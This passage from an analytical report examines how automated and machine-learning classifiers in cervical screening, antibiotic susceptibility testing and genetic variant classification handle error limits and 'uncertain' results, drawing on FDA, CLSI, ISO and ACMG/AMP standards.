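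The FDA's *TPLC*, a record of devices over their lifetime, still lists Genius as the only authorised product in its class. It shows five adverse-event reports in 2026, none involving patient symptoms. Two concerned inadequate instructions for professionals, and others concerned failed or inaccurate output. It also lists a Class II recall, the middle of the FDA's three grades, posted on 24 April.

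In April 2014, the FDA approved an HPV test as the initial screening test for the first time, for women aged 25 and over (Innolitics' *COBAS HPV TEST*). US guidance from 2018, which the FDA cites, recommends either an HPV test alone or an HPV test with a smear every five years for women aged 30 to 65. Because some women have both tests, some US laboratories still read smears from women who have tested negative for the virus.

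All four UK national screening programmes now test for HPV first and use smears mainly to assess women who test positive. *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the Institute of Biomedical Science, a professional body for laboratory staff, reports that as of July the UK National Screening Committee had not recommended routine digital reading of smears and was still reviewing the evidence. It also reports that Scotland had approved digital reading in principle, provided that a validation study shows it to be no worse than current practice.

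Staff shortages explain much of the interest in automated reading. A 2024 survey found 60 vacancies among 426 cytology posts in England, Scotland and Wales. In the year to March 2024, 89% of women in England received their results within 14 days, against a target of 98%. The Institute of Biomedical Science (IBMS) wants the health service to introduce AI-assisted reading in a controlled way, with trained staff responsible for interpreting and reporting every result. It published an earlier paper on the subject with Hologic in 2024.

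### Should machines file negatives again?

Human review is not an especially safe alternative. In Hologic's study, readers with microscopes missed about a quarter of the high-grade slides, and in Manchester most of the lesions missed with automation had been shown to a person. Requiring someone to look at every case therefore does not ensure that they will notice the disease. There is also some evidence that laboratories find more disease when a machine ranks their slides. In *How Pap test automation is playing out*, published in CAP Today, George Pawlick, a co-author of the 1998 AutoPap study, said that a Kaiser laboratory had found 53 additional high-grade cases in a year. That figure reflects the ranking and the second readings as well as the filing, so it is not enough to establish whether filing is safe.

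HPV testing considerably weakens the case for letting a machine file smears without human review. In an HPV-first programme, laboratories already report negative results for most women without anyone looking at a slide, which is most of what AutoPap was for. The remaining smears come from women who carry the virus and are much more likely to have disease.

Suppose 10% of those women have CIN2+, and a machine files the same shares of diseased and healthy slides as FocalPoint did in Manchester. About one in 66 of the filed slides would then come from women with CIN2+, instead of one in 485. The machine would probably also file fewer slides, since more of the healthy women would have minor changes. England's programme offers some protection by inviting women with a positive HPV test and a normal smear back after a year. Even so, a threshold validated on the general population would be wrong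 for this group, for the same reason that the FDA barred AutoPap from high-risk slides.

Automatic filing would also save less time now than it once would have. In a 2026 model cited by IBMS, reviewing and reporting England's 479,125 slides a year takes 103,151 staff hours by microscope and 31,842 with Genius, assuming both are equally accurate. If a machine filed 22% of the slides, and those took an average time to review, it would save about 22,700 hours in a laboratory service that uses microscopes but only about 7,000 in one that uses Genius. These hours are rough because the model leaves out scanning, training and much else. Still, most of the time saved seems to come from making human review faster, and skipping it for some slides adds comparatively little.

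Filing would make more sense for US women who have a smear alongside a negative HPV test, because their risk is already low and there are many such slides to read. A developer would need to show how many of the group's filed slides came from women with disease, and to keep sending a random sample of filed slides to a person after approval. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one filed slide in 1,000 comes from a woman with CIN2+ would take about 3,000 filed slides with no such case among them, and each woman would need a more reliable check than a second look at the same smear.

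## Predicting antibiotic resistance, where each kind of error has its own limit

The FDA capped the share of cervical smears that AutoPap could file but set no maximum error rate. Its guidance on antibiotic susceptibility tests, which show whether a drug is likely to work against a patient's infection, sets a separate limit for each of the most serious kinds of error. It gives much less detail on how many results a device may withhold. A device could therefore meet the limits by withholding results on the microbes it most often gets wrong, which may be mainly the resistant ones.

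### Three kinds of error

In the reference method, technologists put bacteria from the patient into a row of wells, each with twice the antibiotic concentration of the one before, and incubate them for 16 to 24 hours. The lowest concentration that prevents visible growth is the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC). Technologists then classify the bacteria using cut-offs called breakpoints. If the breakpoints for a drug are 1 and 4 µg/mL, for example, bacteria are susceptible if their MIC is 1 or less, intermediate if it is 2, and resistant if it is 4 or more.

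The FDA's *Class II Special Controls Guidance Document* (2009) compares a new device's categories with those from the reference method. In a very major error, the device reports a resistant microbe as susceptible, so the patient may receive a drug that fails. In a major error, it reports a susceptible microbe as resistant. The patient then goes without a drug that would have worked and may get a broader one, which helps resistance spread. In a minor error, one method gives "intermediate" and the other gives "susceptible" or "resistant".

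Each error has its own denominator:

very major error rate = very major errors / microbes resistant by the reference method

major error rate = major errors / microbes susceptible by the reference method

minor error rate = minor errors / all microbes tested

The guidance also uses "essential agreement", which is how often the device's MIC is within one doubling step of the reference MIC. This tolerance works much like a total allowable error, but an error of one step can still change the category. *Typhi Mykrobe*, a paper on software that predicts resistance from the genomes of typhoid bacteria, reports 17 microbes that tested susceptible to ciprofloxacin although they carried a known resistance mutation. Fourteen of them were one doubling step below the breakpoint, where a repeat of the reference test could easily have given the other category.

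### The limits

The FDA's limit on major errors is 3%. Its limit on very major errors depends on how many resistant microbes the study includes, because the 95% confidence interval for the error rate must begin no higher than 1.5% and end no higher than 7.5%. By the FDA's table, a device may make no very major errors on 50 resistant microbes, up to 2 on 100, up to 7 on 200 and up to 13 on 500. A device tested on fewer than 48 cannot pass even if it makes none. The FDA gives no figure for minor errors, but it expects the categories to agree at least 90% of the time and makes exceptions mainly when most of the disagreements are minor.

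CLSI's *Verification of Commercial Microbial Identification and Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing Systems* (2015), known as M52, is for laboratories checking a system that the FDA has already cleared. CLSI reaffirmed it without changes in 2020. Studies that follow CLSI do not all use the same error limits. *Performance of the Vitek 2 Advanced Expert System (AES)* attributes limits of 1.5% for very major errors and 3% for major errors to CLSI. *Performance of direct-from-blood-culture disk diffusion antibiotic susceptibility testing*, which uses CLSI breakpoints, accepts rates under 3% for very major and major errors and up to 10% for minor errors.

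The international standard, ISO 20776-2, no longer limits these errors. According to *Evaluation of several routine methods for fosfomycin and mecillinam susceptibility testing*, the 2007 edition allowed up to 3% for both very major and major errors. The current edition, ISO's *Clinical laboratory testing and in vitro diagnostic test systems* (2021), removed the categories and the three types of error. ISO reasons that a susceptibility test is a measurement, and that a device measures just as well after a committee moves a breakpoint.

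| Source | Very major errors | Major errors | Required agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2009 | Interval test (1.5% and 7.5%) | 3% | 90% for category and for MIC |
| CLSI, as quoted in the Vitek 2 study | 1.5% | 3% | 90% for category and for MIC |
| ISO, 2007 | 3% | 3% | 90% for category |
| ISO, 2021 | None | None | 90% for MIC, with bias within ±30% |

Researchers often misquote these limits. *Performance comparison and clinical validation of two rapid direct identification and antimicrobial* attributes the 3% limits to the 2021 ISO edition, which had dropped them. *Performance of disc diffusion and gradient strip test* gives the 2007 limit for very major errors as 1.5% instead of 3%. *Comparative Analysis of Gradient Diffusion and Disk Diffusion with Agar Dilution* replaces the FDA's interval test with a flat 1.5% limit. A device with 7 errors in 200 would pass the FDA's test but fail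 the flat limit.

After ISO's change, essential agreement cannot be used to assess the many machine learning models that predict a category directly, because they never estimate an MIC. The closest ISO test is the one for devices with only one to three drug concentrations, which uses sensitivity and specificity. *INVICTUS II* gives the required specificity as 95%, which would let a device call 5% of susceptible microbes resistant.

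### Instruments that already abstain

A laboratory has to identify the species before it can choose breakpoints. Many laboratories use MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry, which *Detecting antibiotic resistance* describes. A laser turns proteins from a colony into charged fragments, which travel down a tube. Their travel times produce a spectrum characteristic of the organism, and software looks for the closest match in a library.

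Bruker's widely used Biotyper calculates a match score by multiplying three quantities: the share of the sample's peaks found in the library spectrum, the share of the library's peaks found in the sample, and a measure of how closely the peak heights agree. The software scales the product to a maximum of 1,000 and takes its base-10 logarithm, so a perfect match scores 3. By Bruker's standard bands, a score of 2.0 or more supports a species identification, 1.7 to 2.0 supports only a genus, and anything lower gives no identification. A genus-level result is a partial abstention because the laboratory still learns the genus, but a resistance model built for one species has to abstain without a species identification.

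Bruker set the same score bands for all microbes, but laboratories have challenged them as too strict for yeasts and anaerobic bacteria, which often give weaker spectra. Several laboratories found that they could accept a species identification for these microbes at 1.7 or 1.8 with few additional mistakes. Even a high score is not enough to tell some other microbes apart. *Escherichia coli* and *Shigella*, for example, are so closely related that either can score above 2.0 against the other's spectrum. The score measures similarity, so the same value can mean a different chance of error for each species. A laboratory that wants a fixed error rate would need to calibrate the bands separately for each group of microbes.

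Susceptibility systems abstain too, usually on whole combinations of species and drug. The FDA recommends that software block results where the manufacturer has not shown that the device works. *Evaluation of Q-linea ASTar rapid phenotypic antimicrobial susceptibility testing* describes a rapid system that comes with instructions to run another method before reporting certain results. The Vitek 2, a common automated system, also grades confidence in each report as green, yellow or red.

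### Predicting resistance from genomes

Laboratories can detect resistance from a microbe's genome without waiting to see whether the microbe grows in the presence of each drug. In *Evaluation of a machine learning system for genomic antimicrobial susceptibility determination*, Wittenbach, Conwill and colleagues (2026) tested Keynome gAST, a system made by Day Zero Diagnostics, where many of them worked. The system has a separate model for each combination of species and drug. Each model uses 20-letter stretches of DNA to predict whether a microbe is susceptible, intermediate or resistant. The company trained the models on about 43,000 microbes and tested them on 956 others from patients at a Californian hospital, after removing any near-copies of microbes in the training data.

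The system had no "uncertain" answer for individual microbes. Before the test, the company instead sorted its models into a "qualified" panel and a panel still in development. The last column combines the two:

| | Qualified | In development | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 5,118 | 2,683 | 7,801 |
| Very major errors | 20 of 1,444 (1.4%) | 17 of 373 (4.6%) | 37 of 1,817 (2.0%) |
| Major errors | 28 of 3,576 (0.8%) | 21 of 2,187 (1.0%) | 49 of 5,763 (0.9%) |
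| Minor errors | 113 (2.2%) | 271 (10.1%) | 384 (4.9%) |

The qualified panel meets the FDA's limits, but those limits apply only by analogy because the guidance excludes devices that detect resistance genes. Withholding the other panel reduces coverage to 66% of results. Most of the withheld results were for susceptible microbes, and the qualified panel still covers 79% of results for resistant ones. However, it lacks vancomycin for many of the species that doctors treat with that drug, an important gap that exists partly because resistance is sometimes too rare to provide enough training examples.

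Pooling results across many drugs can hide a bad model. The two panels together would narrowly pass the FDA's test, even though the model for ciprofloxacin and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* missed 7 of 15 resistant microbes. When the 97 combinations were judged separately, 79 had too few microbes for a verdict. Of the qualified models with enough microbes to judge, three passed and five failed.

The test results used to score the model are also uncertain, because the hospital used the Vitek 2 for most of its testing. *Benchmarking four commercial antimicrobial susceptibility testing systems and disk diffusion* (Rhoads, Sherman and colleagues, 2026) found that the Vitek 2 reported 31 of 107 cefepime-resistant microbes as susceptible, a very major error rate of 29%. The study deliberately included many resistant microbes, so the rate in routine use is probably lower. Even so, a model trained on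 results from such a machine may learn its mistakes and score well by repeating them.

An "uncertain" option for individual microbes might have prevented some very major errors. Wittenbach and colleagues compared their system with ResFinder, which looks for known resistance genes and mutations, on 6,553 results. Their percentages imply about 28 very major errors. If the system had abstained whenever it predicted "susceptible" but ResFinder found a resistance marker, it would have avoided about half of these errors and withheld roughly a tenth of results. A developer would have to confirm this on new microbes, but the rule would need no extra sequencing, since both programs use the same genome.

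Looking up known genes does much worse on its own. *Rapid and modular workflows for same-day sequencing-based detection of bloodstream infections* used ResFinder on DNA from 30 positive blood cultures. Predicted and measured categories agreed for 90.3% of results, which barely meets the limit for agreement, but the study reports 18.4% very major errors (7 of 38) and 9.3% major errors (18 of 194). Those denominators add up to 232, the number of correct predictions. If the study left the errors out of the denominators, the correct rates are 15.6% and 8.5%, still far over the limits.

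### Predicting resistance from mass spectra

Laboratories that identify species by mass spectrometry already have a spectrum for each microbe, so a model that predicts resistance from that spectrum could give a result about a day before the usual test. Wiesmann, Enders and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning*, trained six kinds of model on about 15,000 spectra from the University Hospital Münster in Germany. The study covered three species and 11 species-drug combinations.

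They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen resistant microbe gets a higher score than a randomly chosen susceptible one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. The best result was 0.85, for oxacillin resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus*. They did not report very major or major error rates, or let the models abstain. They judged the method not yet good enough to replace routine testing.

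An AUROC of 0.85 is much further from the limits than it may sound. Suppose the scores of resistant and susceptible microbes follow two bell curves of equal width. If the laboratory sets a single cut-off that misses only 3% of resistant microbes, the model will call about 66% of susceptible ones resistant. With two cut-offs and an "uncertain" band between them, the model can misclassify only 3% of each group, but it will classify only 37% of microbes. The very major error rate among the resistant microbes it classifies will still be 8%. Reducing that rate to 3% would cut the share of microbes it classifies to about 11%.

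The models also performed worse on data from another country or a later period. When Wiesmann and colleagues trained on Swiss spectra and tested on German ones, or the reverse, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.23. In the three examples they highlight of models trained on Münster's 2023 data, AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.25 within 18 months. The researchers recommend retraining about twice a year. An abstention threshold would need checking at least as often, because a cut-off that once kept errors to 3% may not do so after the scores have shifted.

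### The same limit in two hospitals

A doctor who reads "susceptible" wants to know how often that answer is wrong. The very major error rate cannot tell them, because it is a share of resistant microbes and not of "susceptible" answers. Let p be the share of microbes that are resistant, v the very major error rate and m the major error rate. Leaving out intermediate results,

share of "susceptible" answers that are wrong = vp / (vp + (1 − m)(1 − p))

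If v and m are both 3%, the results depend heavily on p:

| Share of microbes that are resistant | "Susceptible" answers that are wrong | "Resistant" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 22% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 62% | 4.7% | 1.9% |

The range is realistic even within one hospital. In Münster, 11% of *S. aureus* samples were resistant to oxacillin and 62% to benzylpenicillin.

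Suppose two hospitals both want at most 1% of their "susceptible" answers to be wrong. If 10% of microbes at the first hospital are resistant, it can accept a very major error rate of 8.8%, which is well above every professional limit. The second hospital can accept only 1.0% if half of its microbes are resistant, which is below all of those limits.

The abstention thresholds differ for the same reason. Suppose the first hospital releases "susceptible" only when a calibrated model gives less than a 2% chance of resistance. In the second hospital, the odds of resistance are nine times higher before anyone looks at the microbe, so a genome or spectrum that implies a 2% chance in the first hospital implies about 16% in the second. If resistant microbes look alike in both places, one cut-off on the model's raw score will give both hospitals the same very major error rate. The second hospital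 could therefore meet the professional limit while releasing some answers that have about a 16% chance of being wrong.

The FDA's denominator is still useful because it lets manufacturers test devices in different places and compare the results. It also exposes a device that calls every microbe susceptible. Where 1% of microbes are resistant, such a device would be wrong only 1% of the time, but its very major error rate would be 100%. The sensible course is to keep the professional limit as a minimum requirement and add a local limit on wrong "susceptible" answers, recalculated as resistance changes.

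### Passing by withholding the resistant microbes

Models often train on fewer resistant microbes than susceptible ones, so a confidence threshold may withhold predictions for resistant microbes more often. Suppose a model receives 5,000 microbes, 500 of them resistant, and calls 50 of the resistant ones susceptible. Its very major error rate is 10%, which exceeds the limit for that kind of error.

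The developer then adds an "uncertain" option. The model abstains on 300 resistant microbes and 100 susceptible ones, and makes 5 very major errors on the other 200 resistant microbes. That is 2.5%, and the FDA's table allows up to 7 errors in 200. Coverage is high, at 92%, but the model now answers for only 40% of resistant microbes. The patients who carry the remaining 300 are the most likely to be taking a drug that does not work, and they must wait for the ordinary test.

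Current studies treat withheld results in different ways. Rhoads and colleagues left out results that a manufacturer's software had suppressed and did not record how many tests were invalid, so each system's error rates came from a different set of results. *Reducing time-to-result in bloodstream infections* excluded results in the "area of technical uncertainty", a zone near some breakpoints where European guidance warns that tests are unreliable. *INVICTUS II* counted such results as resistant. If the model in the example also makes 20 major errors, the choice of rule changes its score completely:

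| How the study counts an abstention | Very major errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 20 of 4,400 (0.5%) |
| As "resistant" | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 120 of 4,500 (2.7%) |
| As an error | 305 of 500 (61%) | 120 of 4,500 (2.7%) |

Counting abstentions as "resistant" is fair if the laboratory tells doctors to avoid the drug until the ordinary test is finished. That would be good advice in this example, since three-quarters of the withheld microbes are resistant. If the laboratory reports nothing, the same scoring gives the model credit for answers that nobody received. Counting every abstention as an error is too harsh, because a delayed result usually does less harm than a false "susceptible".

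A better rule would require studies to account for every microbe that enters the test, including those with suppressed or invalid results, and to report coverage separately for resistant and susceptible microbes. A regulator could then set a minimum for each. The FDA could adapt its existing limit, which allows a device to fail to grow at most 10% of the microbes in any species. The model in the example would pass a 10% cap on all abstentions, because it abstains on 8% of microbes overall, but it would fail the same cap on resistant microbes, because it abstains on 60% of them.

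Developers should report these figures for each combination of species and drug, using a threshold they fixed before the test. This requires many more resistant microbes than most studies have. To show with 95% confidence that the very major error rate among answered cases is below 3%, a developer needs the model to answer for 99 resistant microbes and make no very major errors. If 10% of microbes are resistant, the developer must test about 1,000 microbes for one drug if the model never abstains, and about 2,500 if it answers for only 40% of the resistant ones.

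## Classifying genetic variants, where "uncertain" is an official answer

Genetics laboratories treat uncertainty as an answer in its own right, whereas studies of antibiotic resistance have no agreed way to count results that a laboratory withholds. When a genetics laboratory finds a change in a patient's DNA (a variant) and cannot tell whether it causes disease, it reports a variant of "uncertain significance". The profession has set how sure a laboratory must be before it reports anything more definite, and researchers have worked out how much a computer's prediction should count towards that certainty.

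### Five classes and a 90% rule

The guideline in use is *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015), which the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued jointly with the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). It divides variants in genes that cause single-gene disorders into five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign.

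"Likely pathogenic" and "likely benign" each mean more than 90% certainty. Richards and colleagues call this figure arbitrary and offer it so that laboratories will use "likely" in the same way. An earlier cancer guideline required 95%, but the ACMG/AMP working group thought doctors and patients would tolerate slightly more error. According to *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?*, the group also considered 90% high enough that doctors could act on it and laboratories would not often have to downgrade a variant later.

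By Chow's rule, a 90% threshold makes sense if an uncertain result does a tenth as much harm as a wrong one, and a 95% threshold if it does a twentieth as much. The guideline does not estimate either harm. *Clinical implications and considerations for evaluation of in silico algorithms* discusses the trade-off in general terms, noting that a correct definite class helps the patient directly, while a wrong one can mean an incorrect or missed diagnosis. The same 90% threshold applies to "likely benign" and "likely pathogenic", although the two errors have different consequences. A false "likely benign" can leave a disease undiagnosed. A false "likely pathogenic" can lead to unnecessary treatment, and relatives who lack the variant may stop having check-ups they need.

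A laboratory classifies a variant using 28 criteria, each with a set strength. A variant that destroys a gene whose loss is known to cause the disease counts as very strong evidence. A variant that appears in a sick child and in neither parent is strong evidence, if tests confirm who the parents are. Absence from databases of the general population is moderate evidence, and agreement among computer predictions is only supporting evidence. Other criteria count towards "benign", such as a variant being too common to cause a rare disease. One strong and one moderate piece of evidence are enough to classify a variant as likely pathogenic. If the evidence satisfies no rule, or conflicts, the variant defaults to uncertain significance.

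Most people at a 2013 workshop on the draft wanted a points system. The working group decided against one because points would imply a numerical understanding of the evidence that nobody yet had.

### The probabilities behind the rules

*Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2018) showed that the rules nevertheless work much like a calculation with Bayes' rule, which the ACMG/AMP committee had not considered. The calculation starts from a prior, the probability that a variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence. Each item of evidence then multiplies the odds.

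They illustrated it with a prior of 10%. A test of several relevant genes might turn up ten variants, of which perhaps one is the cause of the disease. The rules fitted best when the odds for each strength were the square of the odds for the next weaker one: 2.08 for supporting evidence, 4.3 for moderate, 18.7 for strong and 350 for very strong. Evidence for "benign" divides by the same numbers. The probability after seeing the evidence is

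posterior = (odds × prior) / ((odds − 1) × prior + 1)

One supporting item of evidence gives a probability of 0.208 / 1.108, or 19%. One strong item gives 1.87 / 2.77, or 68%. Neither reaches 90%, so a variant with only one of them stays uncertain. A strong and a moderate item together give odds of about 81 and raise the probability to 90%.

Because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker, in *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines*, could turn the strengths into points: 1, 2, 4 and 8, with minus signs for benign evidence. With a 10% prior, the points correspond to these probabilities:

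| Points | Probability that the variant is pathogenic | Class |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.5% | Likely benign |
| −1 | 5% | Likely benign |
| 0 | 10% | Uncertain |
| 1 | 19% | Uncertain |
| 4 | 68% | Uncertain |
| 5 | 81% | Uncertain |
| 6 | 90% | Likely pathogenic |
| 8 | 97.5% | Likely pathogenic |
| 10 | 99.4% | Pathogenic |

In the 2018 reading, "pathogenic" requires a probability of pathogenicity above 99%, and "benign" requires one below 0.1%. Two of the guideline's 18 rules do not fit these thresholds. Two strong items of evidence make a variant "pathogenic" under the guideline but give a probability of only 97.5%. One very strong and one moderate item give 99.4%, but the guideline classifies the variant as only "likely pathogenic". Tavtigian and colleagues found no prior and odds that would reconcile all 18 rules. They were more concerned about the first mismatch, because that rule overstates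 the evidence.

The prior matters as much as the evidence in estimating the probability that a variant is pathogenic, just as the share of resistant microbes mattered for the two hospitals in the previous section. Six points of evidence give a probability of 90% with a prior of 10%, 79% with a prior of 4.4%, and 45% with a prior of 1%. Richards and colleagues therefore advise more caution with variants found in healthy people or unrelated to the reason for the test. However, they also want each variant to have the same class in every patient. This keeps reports consistent between laboratories, but the 90% figure is accurate only for patients whose prior is near 10%.

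### The next version is still a draft

SVC v4.0, the successor to the 2015 guideline, is late. ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a note by developers of variant classification software, expected it in 2024. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, announced a third pilot for March 2026. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) records that the draft's method of calculating points was still changing on 23 July, and ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* has a warning against clinical use. No final version seems to have followed, so the 2015 guideline still applies.

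ACMG (2025) explained that the draft keeps the five classes and makes the point system official. The draft sorts evidence into two main types: observations of people, and predictive and functional data. It also splits "uncertain" into low, middle and high. In the pilot, variants with 0 or 1 point counted as low and those with 4 or 5 counted as high.

The draft seems to require less evidence before a laboratory can call a variant "benign". The 2018 limit, a 0.1% chance that the variant is pathogenic, takes −7 points to reach. Teaching slides from Mayo Clinic (2026) put the cut-off at −6, and those from Laner (2026) at −4, the same as in the pilot. With a 10% prior, −4 points leave a 0.6% chance.

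Even with a points system, people given the same evidence can disagree about whether to abstain. Biesecker and colleagues gave curators 30 variants, and each variant received about 26 classifications. On a simple scale of pathogenic, uncertain or benign, agreement exceeded 90% for 28 of them. Curators disagreed most about a deletion that should have scored 7 points, which sixteen called likely pathogenic and ten left uncertain.

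### Putting a computer's score on the scale

Many uncertain variants are missense variants, which swap one amino acid in a protein for another. Dozens of programs predict whether such a swap does damage, often based on how little that position has changed during evolution. Under the 2015 guideline, their predictions together count as at most one piece of supporting evidence, and only if several programs agree. The guideline also advises against classifying a variant on predictions alone.

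Researchers at ClinGen, a US consortium that curates knowledge about genes and disease, set out to measure what a prediction is worth. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, worked through 13 programs as follows:

1. They took missense variants that laboratories had already classified as benign or pathogenic, or likely so, in the public database ClinVar. After they removed variants that the programs were known to have trained on, 11,834 were left, in 1,914 genes.
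2. They estimated a prior from gnomAD, a database of variants in the wider population. About 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes appeared to be pathogenic.
3. Around each score that a program gave, they drew a narrow window and calculated how likely a variant in it was to be pathogenic. They gave benign variants extra weight, because ClinVar contains far more pathogenic ones than the population does.
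4. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 resamples of the data to find a cautious bound on each estimate.
5. For each strength of pathogenic evidence, they set the cut-off at the lowest score above which every window met the required odds, even at the cautious bound. They worked downwards in the same way for benign evidence.

Step 5 avoids treating an average error rate as if it applied to each case, a mistake described in the first section. Pejaver and colleagues also tried averaging over all scores beyond a cut-off, but rejected that method because strong scores could offset weak ones near the cut-off.

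The results for REVEL, a program that combines the scores of several others into one between 0 and 1, were:

| REVEL score | Evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 or less | Strong, benign | −4 |
| Above 0.016, up to 0.183 | Moderate, benign | −2 |
| Above 0.183, up to 0.290 | Supporting, benign | −1 |
| Between 0.290 and 0.644 | None | 0 |
| 0.644 to below 0.773 | Supporting, pathogenic | 1 |
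| 0.773 to below 0.932 | Moderate, pathogenic | 2 |
| 0.932 or more | Strong, pathogenic | 4 |

A score in the middle band does not count as evidence when classifying a variant. For most of the programs, 26% to 50% of the gnomAD variants were in that band or had no score, and for three programs more than half were.

The developers' own cut-offs were much worse. For CADD, a popular program, the developers recommended treating a score of 20 as a sign of damage, and 65% of the gnomAD variants scored at least that high. After calibration, a score of 20 was evidence that a variant is harmless. Requiring two or three popular programs to agree at their developers' cut-offs did not reach even the "supporting" level of evidence.

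Here the model never determines the result on its own, unlike AutoPap or the autoverification software. The profession sets the confidence scale, and the model's score adds or subtracts points on it. When the score falls in the middle band, the model abstains, but the laboratory can still classify the variant using the family's history or an experiment on the protein. A laboratory must also choose one program before seeing its scores, so that nobody can pick the program whose score suits them best.

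### The limit works in one direction

The limit is effective on the pathogenic side, where the best possible score earns four points. That raises a variant's probability of being pathogenic from 10% to 68%, which leaves it uncertain without other evidence. Some geneticists still worried that laboratories would see too many strong predictions. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* checked the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one strong prediction of pathogenicity per person. Such predictions made up about 1% of each person's rare missense variants in disease genes.

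A model's prediction alone can be enough to classify a variant as "likely benign". With a 10% prior probability that the variant is pathogenic, one point of benign evidence lowers the probability below 10%, the limit for that category. The 2015 rules require two supporting benign items, but Pejaver and colleagues suggest that one moderate prediction could satisfy that rule with no other evidence. Six of the 13 programs placed most variants in the moderate benign band. Classifying variants this way is hard to reconcile with the 2015 advice against relying on predictions alone.

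At the weakest score that counts as moderate benign evidence, about 8 variants in 1,000 would be pathogenic, given the 4.41% prior, which is fairly safe. But at that prior, a rare missense variant that nobody has examined is 95.6% likely to be harmless, which is more than "likely benign" requires. The guideline still classifies such a variant as uncertain, so it seems intended to require some evidence as well as a high probability.

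In the pilot of the new guideline, one missense variant was classified as "likely benign" at −1 point using only predictive data, and 42% of the curators disagreed with the result. Another reached 8 points, or "likely pathogenic", also on predictive data alone. Predictive data may include more than a computer's score, but if the final version allows it to make a variant "likely pathogenic" by itself, the limit on the pathogenic side will be looser too.

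### Do the cut-offs hold?

Pejaver and colleagues tested their cut-offs on 9,114 variants that entered ClinVar later. The evidence was as strong as intended in nearly every band, and the only band on the pathogenic side that fell short did so narrowly. These results are good support for the cut-offs, but the test shares two weaknesses with the calibration.

Both sets excluded variants that laboratories had called uncertain or disagreed about. The cut-offs therefore come from settled cases, although laboratories most need them for the kinds of variants that were excluded.

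A program could also look accurate because its own score helped decide the label, since laboratories have used these programs for years to classify variants. Removing the variants that a program trained on does not solve this problem. Pejaver and colleagues recommend that ClinVar record which program and score each laboratory used, which would let later researchers exclude such cases.

A cut-off that is right on average can be wrong for a particular gene. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* recalibrated REVEL, MutPred2 and Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense for individual genes and for groups of similar protein regions. It then reclassified variants that expert panels had already assessed, changing only the points from these predictors. Suppose a variant has 4 points from other evidence and a REVEL score of 0.75. The general cut-offs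 add 1 point, and the variant remains uncertain, with an 81% probability of being pathogenic. If the gene's own cut-offs make the same score moderate evidence, worth 2 points, the total becomes 6 and the variant is classified as likely pathogenic.

Few genes have enough data for a gene-specific cut-off. The 2022 calibration used about six variants per gene on average, while each window needed at least 100. Pooling similar regions is a reasonable compromise, though it brings back some of the averaging that gene-specific cut-offs are meant to remove.

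Pejaver and colleagues did not test their cut-offs separately by ancestry, and they kept only variants with a frequency below 1% in gnomAD as a whole. A harmless variant that is common in a poorly sampled population can look rare by that measure. Laboratories have also definitively classified fewer variants from such populations. A laboratory that serves these populations should check the cut-offs against its own past cases before relying on the stated strengths of evidence.

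The odds required for "strong" evidence depend on the calibration. Pejaver and colleagues used a prior of 4.41% instead of 10%, which raised the required odds from 18.7 to 33.5. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* applied their procedure to the models AlphaMissense and ESM1b and to a new model of its own, but used the 10% prior and its lower odds. If 4.41% is the right prior, a variant whose evidence just qualifies as strong has a 61% chance of being pathogenic under the first calibration and 46% under the second, though it earns four points under both.

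### Counting the same evidence twice

Tavtigian and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying odds is correct only if the items of evidence are independent. Computer predictions are often not independent of the other evidence. A program may give a variant a high score because it sits in a part of the protein that evolution has kept unchanged. Under the guideline, a variant's location in a critical region separately counts as moderate evidence, often for much the same reason.

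Without a correction, a strong computational prediction and a variant's location in a critical region add up to 6 points, which corresponds to a 90% probability that the variant is pathogenic. If the location adds no new information, the probability is only 68%. Pejaver and colleagues therefore limit the two together to 4 points. They set no limit on combining a prediction with evidence about how common a variant is, provided that the prediction program doesn't use frequency itself.

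The limit of 4 is a judgment, and they say that further analysis should determine the right maximum. It probably gives too few points when the two items differ, but that leads to an uncertain result, whereas too many points lead to a false diagnosis. The draft guideline extends the idea by adding up the points within each group of evidence and capping the total before passing it on, according to ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*.

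The same question arises with *OtoVCE*, a 2026 system that uses a language model to supply evidence on variants linked to hearing loss and multiplies odds in the same way. Its developers argue that the kinds of evidence it combines are largely distinct and that the cap on computational evidence limits the effect of any remaining overlap. But the cap covers only the prediction programs, so it would not prevent double counting if the language model drew on a published experiment that a curator had already counted.

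### What an uncertain result costs the patient

When a laboratory withholds a potassium result, a nurse can usually draw another tube. But an uncertain variant may stay uncertain for years, until other families with the same variant are found or someone tests the protein. In calling the variant uncertain, the laboratory abstains, often without deferring the case to any particular person or test.

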